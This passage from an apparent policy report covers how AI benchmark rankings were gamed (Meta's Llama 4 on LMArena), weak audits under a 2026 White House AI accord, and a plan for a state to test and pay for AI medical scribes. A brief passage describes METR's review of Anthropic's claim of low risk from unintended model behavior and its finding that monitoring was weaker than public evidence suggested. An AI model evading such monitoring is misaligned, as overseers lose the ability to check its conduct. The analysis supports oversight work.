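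In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place in a chatbot ranking then called Chatbot Arena. The ranking comes from the website LMArena, where visitors put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer. The second-place version was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, and its answers were long and chatty. The version the public could download came 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer. Meta denied training its models on test questions and said it routinely tries out custom versions.

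*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) then reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the release. LMArena let companies do this and publish only the scores they liked. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI developer that competes on the ranking and is unrelated to Cohere Health. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis and said private testing was open to every developer.

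Private testing can raise a company's published score without improving its model. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, and luck typically moves each one's score up or down by 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, and the company will publish that one. An honest company that ran one test would look worse, even if its model were just as good.

None of this required a false answer to a test, so most of it resembles building to the test more than fraud. Visitors did prefer the chatty version, but advertising its rank alongside a different product was misleading. That is close to the government's allegation that NextGen used a separate product for the test scripts.

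What the ranking measures matters more to a government buyer than whether it is fair, because visitors' votes don't show whether a chatbot can apply a Medicare coverage rule. An agency would learn more by testing with its own secret cases, but most commercial AI runs on the vendor's computers, so the vendor receives every question the agency asks. The agency must then either trust the vendor not to study the questions or write new ones each time, as the Leapfrog Group does by giving hospitals different sets of dangerous test orders.

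### The auditors under the White House Accord

Federal purchasing terms protect the government as a customer. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is meant to check how the companies manage their own systems. Its timetable calls for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

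The auditors start a month before the standards are ready. Until then, they can check whether a company follows its own rules, but not whether those rules are adequate. A company could also choose its auditor, agree on the scope of the work and then argue that the new standards fall outside the contract. The gap will do little harm if the contracts require audits to follow the standards once they exist, because it is short and auditors will need some weeks to learn how a company works.

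The AI companies hire their own auditors, so each company chooses who examines it and the auditor has a reason to please its client. EHR vendors also chose and paid the firms that certified their products, but ONC decided which firms could certify and published the test procedures. Companies pay for their own financial audits too, but common accounting rules apply and investors who relied on the accounts can sue. A voluntary accord gives outsiders no similar right to sue.

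An auditor's freedom to publish will matter as much as who pays it. Two of the six companies already have arrangements with outside evaluators that suggest what to expect. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes letting four outside groups publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

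These terms are better than those in the EHR contracts that stopped hospitals from disclosing faults, and much better than the silence around WISeR's first three months. But redactions can still hide the evidence that matters most. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through behavior their developers had not intended. METR tentatively agreed, mainly because it thought the models were not yet capable enough. It also judged that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, partly because of examples that the published version leaves out. Readers therefore cannot check that judgment against the examples.

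## Checking an AI adoption program before paying for it

A government that subsidizes an AI tool can check for most of the EHR program's failures before it spends much. For example, a state might be choosing between two vendors to supply AI scribes to 1,000 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in small practices. Subscriptions cost from $99 to more than $600 per physician a month, according to *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*. At $200 a month per clinician, the state would pay $2.4 million a year.

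| Step | EHR failure it guards against | Cost to the state | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the result wanted and who should feel it | Agencies measured adoption and use but not quality or safety | Losing supporters who wanted a different result | Wording the result so loosely that anything satisfies it |
| 2. Choose what to pay for and what only to report | Dead letter boxes | Paying for some licenses that nobody uses | Demoting a paid measure to a reported one after a bad year |
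| 3. Test on cases the vendor has not seen, and again after installation | The 16 drug codes | About 113 hours of clinicians' time per round | Supplying a better version for the test |
| 4. Ask users and let them refuse | Clinicians stuck with software they had not chosen | A short survey, and some unused licenses | Managers pressing staff to accept the tool and praise it |
| 5. Pay in stages | Most of the money was gone before Congress dealt with exchange | A six-month wait for some clinicians | Lavishing support on the pilot practices |
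| 6. Publish results by vendor | Contracts that kept customers quiet about faults | Fewer bidders | Signing up only the practices likely to do well |
| 7. Set an end date | A hospital penalty still in force 15 years after the first payments | Some practices lose a tool they rely on | Lobbying for extensions |

### The result and who should feel it

A medical practice can use the time an AI scribe saves to send its doctors home earlier or to book more patients. If the state asks only for "efficiency", the practice manager will decide which. The state might want clinicians to be less exhausted, without more errors in patients' notes or higher bills for the same care.

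Randomized trials offer some support for the first part. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles spent two months comparing 238 doctors assigned to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival called Nabla, or neither. Doctors with Nabla cut their time on notes by 9.5 percent relative to the control group. The difference for DAX was 1.7 percent and could be due to chance. Yet doctors with either scribe reported a lighter task load, by 32 to 40 points on a 400-point scale, and scored better on a burnout survey.

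*New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, from UW Health in Wisconsin, describes a trial that randomly split 66 clinicians into three waves of 22. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that work exhaustion fell and documentation time dropped by 0.36 hours a day.

The participants in both trials knew whether they had a scribe, so enthusiasm may have improved their survey answers. Reducing exhaustion is still a better goal here than reducing work at night, for which the evidence is mixed. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a study in which doctors with DAX saved 46 seconds per patient but spent more time in the EHR after hours. AONL's *Study analyzes impact of Providence’s ambient AI* reports that after-hours documentation at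 the health system Providence fell only after a delay.

### What $2,400 buys

The largest study of time savings from AI scribes, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, was not randomized. It compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five academic health systems. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, clinicians with a scribe spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation but only 13.4 fewer in the EHR overall. They may have spent the difference checking notes or answering messages. *Administrative AI* (2026), from the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which studies whether health technology is worth its price, puts the saving at only about two hours per physician a year.

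To turn these results into prices, assume that a clinician has 150 eight-hour clinic days a year with ten visits each:

| Evidence | Time saved | Hours a year | Price per hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHTI | 2 hours a year | 2 | $1,200 |
| UCLA trial, Nabla | 23 seconds a note | 10 | $250 |
| Five health systems | 13.4 minutes per eight scheduled hours | 34 | $72 |
| Wisconsin trial | 0.36 hours a day | 54 | $44 |

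HealthDay's *Background AI Scribe Can Help Doctors During Patient Visits* reports that UCLA doctors using Nabla spent 41 fewer seconds on each note, but the control group also spent 18 fewer, so the scribe probably saved 23 seconds. The studies measured time differently, and a systematic review, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rates the evidence on documentation time as low certainty. A state that expects to pay $44 per hour saved could easily pay several times that.

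The state could pay for licenses, for notes the scribe drafts, or for measured time saved. UCLA doctors used their scribes in about 30 percent of visits, which would be 450 notes a year here. If each method pays the average clinician about $2,400, the rates are $5.33 a note or $72 an hour:

| Clinician | Paid by license | Paid by note | Paid by hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average user | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
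| Never turns the scribe on | $2,400 | $0 | $0 |
| Turns it on for every visit and deletes the drafts | $2,400 | $8,000 | $0 |
| Primary care clinician, average use | $2,400 | $2,400 | $4,500 |
| Surgeon, average use | $2,400 | $2,400 | $500 |

Paying by the note is the worst choice, because it repeats the mistake of counting usage and costs the most when the drafts are useless. Paying by the hour saved directs money to the clinicians whom scribes help most. In the five health systems, primary care clinicians saved 25 minutes per eight scheduled hours, while surgeons saved only 2.8 minutes, which could be due to chance.

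But the state could get most of that advantage by giving licenses only to primary care, at about $38 per hour saved. It should also leave out practices that would buy scribes anyway. PHTI cites a survey in which every large health system questioned had already adopted AI for documentation. Even among small practices, if four in ten would have bought a scribe without help, each extra hour saved would cost $64.

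### What scribes do to the bills

Scribes can raise the level, from 1 to 5, at which a doctor bills a visit by recording a problem the doctor dealt with but would not have written down. PHTI cites a KLAS Research report on the scribe vendor Suki, which Suki hosts on its website. At one hospital system that adopted a scribe, level 5 visits rose by 5 percent and level 4 visits by 7 percent among established patients, bringing in $1,004 more per clinician a month. Pennic (2026), in *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste*, uses the same figures to argue that scribes have given hospitals an automated way to raise revenue.

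Estimates from university researchers are much lower. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,565 doctors at UCSF, 698 of whom adopted an AI scribe. The adopters billed 5.8 percent more units of work, and insurers did not deny more of their claims, according to UCSF. UCSF's *IMPACC News* puts the gain at $3,044 per doctor a year, or about $250 a month.

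In the five health systems, the gain was $167 a month at Medicare rates. Clinicians also saw about two more patients a month, so the gain works out to $79 per extra visit. That is less than Medicare pays for many routine visits, so the extra visits might explain the whole increase.

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents insurers, blames hospitals' AI billing and documentation tools for $942 million in extra costs over two years, according to The News International's *AI tools for health generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (2026). That estimate covers much more than scribes, and it comes from the companies paying the bills. The companies that make the tools blame the billing system instead, according to LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026).

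Axios reported that insurers and providers at a Peterson Health Technology Institute workshop agreed that billing levels had risen, but that good data for 2025 did not yet exist. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health is leading a nationwide study of AI scribes and spending.

Scribes therefore probably raise bills, though the amount is still uncertain. If the state's 1,000 clinicians billed like those in the five health systems, insurers and patients would pay about $2 million a year on top of the $2.4 million subsidy. With the Suki report's figure, they would pay $12 million. The UCSF gain would also cover a $200 license, which weakens the case for subsidizing practices that can bill this way. Many rural clinics can't, because Medicare pays them a flat rate per visit.

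The state should report billing levels for each practice and never pay for raising them. It can also distinguish upcoding from better records, which Medicare had no way to do with EHRs, because an AI scribe works from a recording. If a note lists a second problem, an auditor can check whether the doctor discussed it. Vendors would have to keep some recordings for a few months, with patients' consent, and a vendor whose scribe encourages upcoding would prefer to delete them.

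### The case for and against paying for results

Paying for results makes the vendor bear the risk that its product doesn't work. PHTI argued in July 2026 that payment for clinical AI should depend on outcomes, but warned that current pay-for-performance schemes give providers too little reason to adopt the technology (PHTI, 2026).

In August 2026, Ambience Healthcare, one of the vendors in the five-system study, announced contracts that put its fees at risk. *Ambience Healthcare Launches The Ambience Standard* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the fees depend on meeting targets that Ambience agrees with each health system, including less documentation time, accurate coding and better profit margins.

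The contracts are too new to judge, but a state shouldn't copy the margin target. A hospital can improve its margin by billing Medicare more. *Policy brief*, a paper on scribes and coding, reports that Ambience had already advertised its platform as one that "drives revenue-cycle performance". The hospital and the vendor would both gain from higher bills, and the insurer that pays those bills is not a party to the contract.

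Time saved is a better target, but estimates of it are noisy. The UCLA trial had about 80 doctors in each group, and its estimate for Nabla could still be off by almost eight percentage points either way. Comparing five doctors who have a scribe with five who don't would make the margin of error about four times as wide. If the scribe really saved 9.5 percent, more than a quarter of such comparisons would still show it adding time, and the vendor would lose its fee by chance.

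A contract could do without a comparison group by measuring each doctor against her own past. Under that contract, the buyer would have paid for 41 seconds saved per note at UCLA, when the scribe saved 23. At UCSF, most of the time saved went to doctors who had been slow at notes beforehand, so a vendor paid this way would recruit slow writers. A doctor who shared in the payment could also write notes slowly on purpose during the baseline month.

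Results that matter to patients take longer to appear and depend more on who the patients are. In October 2012 Medicare began cutting payments to hospitals whose patients returned unusually often within 30 days, based on about three years of past records. Hospitals with many poor patients, who often have less help at home, were more likely to lose money. The Cures Act required Medicare to compare hospitals with others that had a similar share of poor patients, but the change took effect only in October 2018. An AI scribe might likewise save less time in a clinic where many patients need interpreters, and a vendor paid by results would avoid that clinic.

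In this case the state should pay for licenses in primary care and use the results to decide whether to continue. It could hold back a fifth of the fee, $480 per clinician a year, and pay it only if the scribe's notes contain no more serious errors than notes clinicians write themselves. The vendor has more control over errors than over how much doctors work in the evening, and the state can test every vendor on the same cases.

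### Testing the notes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes. They used AI models to look for possible errors in the 565 notes and then try to refute each error. About 31 percent of the notes had at least one error that the models did not refute, most often in allergies, medications or patients' identities. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12.

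The share of notes found to have errors depends heavily on who checks them and by what standard. When Fox and colleagues replaced their strict instructions to the checker with lenient ones, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3 to 79.0 percent. They also cite a vendor's report that an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4 percent of its notes, while clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2 percent. If a state asked each vendor for its error rate, the differences would mostly reflect the vendors' standards for counting errors.

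The state should therefore do its own checking. It could write scripts for 150 new consultations, have actors perform them, and collect a note on each from both scribes and a clinician. Reviewers who don't know who wrote which note would judge all 450 notes by the same written standard. At 15 minutes a note, the review would take about 113 hours and measure each scribe's error rate to within about seven percentage points.

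Including clinicians' own notes matters because they contain errors too. In another vendor's study, reviewers found invented content in 31 percent of AI notes and 20 percent of physicians' notes.

The state can run the test through an ordinary customer account so that the vendor can't supply a special version for it. It should repeat the test every six months with new consultations, and check some notes against recordings of real visits, because acted consultations lack interruptions such as a crying toddler. It should also require version numbers. Fox and colleagues could not get one for any of the three scribes they tested, so nobody can be sure which versions those were.

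Vendors point out that a clinician signs every note, but a doctor who saves 23 seconds on each note loses that time if she spends half a minute longer rereading it.

### Asking users and letting them refuse

Surveys and logs can give different results for AI scribes, as they did for the billing rules. In one medical group, most clinicians reported saving hours a week outside clinic, but logs showed that frequent users spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes, and burnout did not change significantly, according to *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent after 30 days, but it compared clinicians with their own earlier answers. Some may have signed up during an unusually bad month, in which case their burnout might have fallen without the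 scribe.

The state needs both kinds of evidence, and the survey answers should go to an outside body, so that managers can't see who complained.

Clinicians should also be free to turn the scribe off, and patients to refuse the recording. Only 32 percent of adopters in the five health systems used their scribe in at least half of their visits. They saved about 21 minutes per eight scheduled hours, compared with 9 for the others, but they had chosen to use it that often, perhaps because their visits suited the tool. A usage quota would make others turn the scribe on and ignore the draft, and the state could no longer rely on low use as a sign that something was wrong. The state should ask clinicians who stop using the scribe why, and stop paying for their licenses after three months.

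### Stages, vendors' names and the end date

PHTI wants payment rates to start high enough to encourage adoption and then fall as costs drop and evidence accumulates, according to MedCity News' *How Should Clinical AI Be Paid For* (2026). HITECH's payments to doctors also started high and fell, but on a schedule that Congress had fixed in advance.

The state could instead begin with 600 volunteers, randomly assigning 200 to one vendor's scribe, 200 to the other's, and 200 to a six-month waiting list. Licenses for this stage would cost $480,000. With groups of that size, the state could measure time savings to within about five percentage points, compared with almost eight at UCLA. It would buy licenses for the other clinicians only if exhaustion fell relative to the waiting group and the notes passed the error test.

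A vendor could still win this stage by sending trainers to every pilot practice and withdrawing them afterwards. The contract should fix the price and the level of support for all three years, before the practices depend on the product.

The state should publish the results with product names, to help other buyers. When Duke University researchers tested two scribes with the same doctors, one saved more time and the doctors liked it more, but the published summary, *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), calls them only "product A" and "product B". The state should also publish the margins of error, because a league table would hide how uncertain the differences between products are. At UCLA, Nabla beat the control group and DAX did not, but the two estimates overlap so much that the trial does not show that Nabla is better than DAX.

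The subsidy should end after three years unless the legislature votes to renew it after seeing the results. HITECH's bonuses had an end date, but its hospital penalty did not. An end date also protects the state if prices fall. The online doctors' network Doximity already offers a free scribe, and the state should test it for errors in the same way before paying $200 a month for another.
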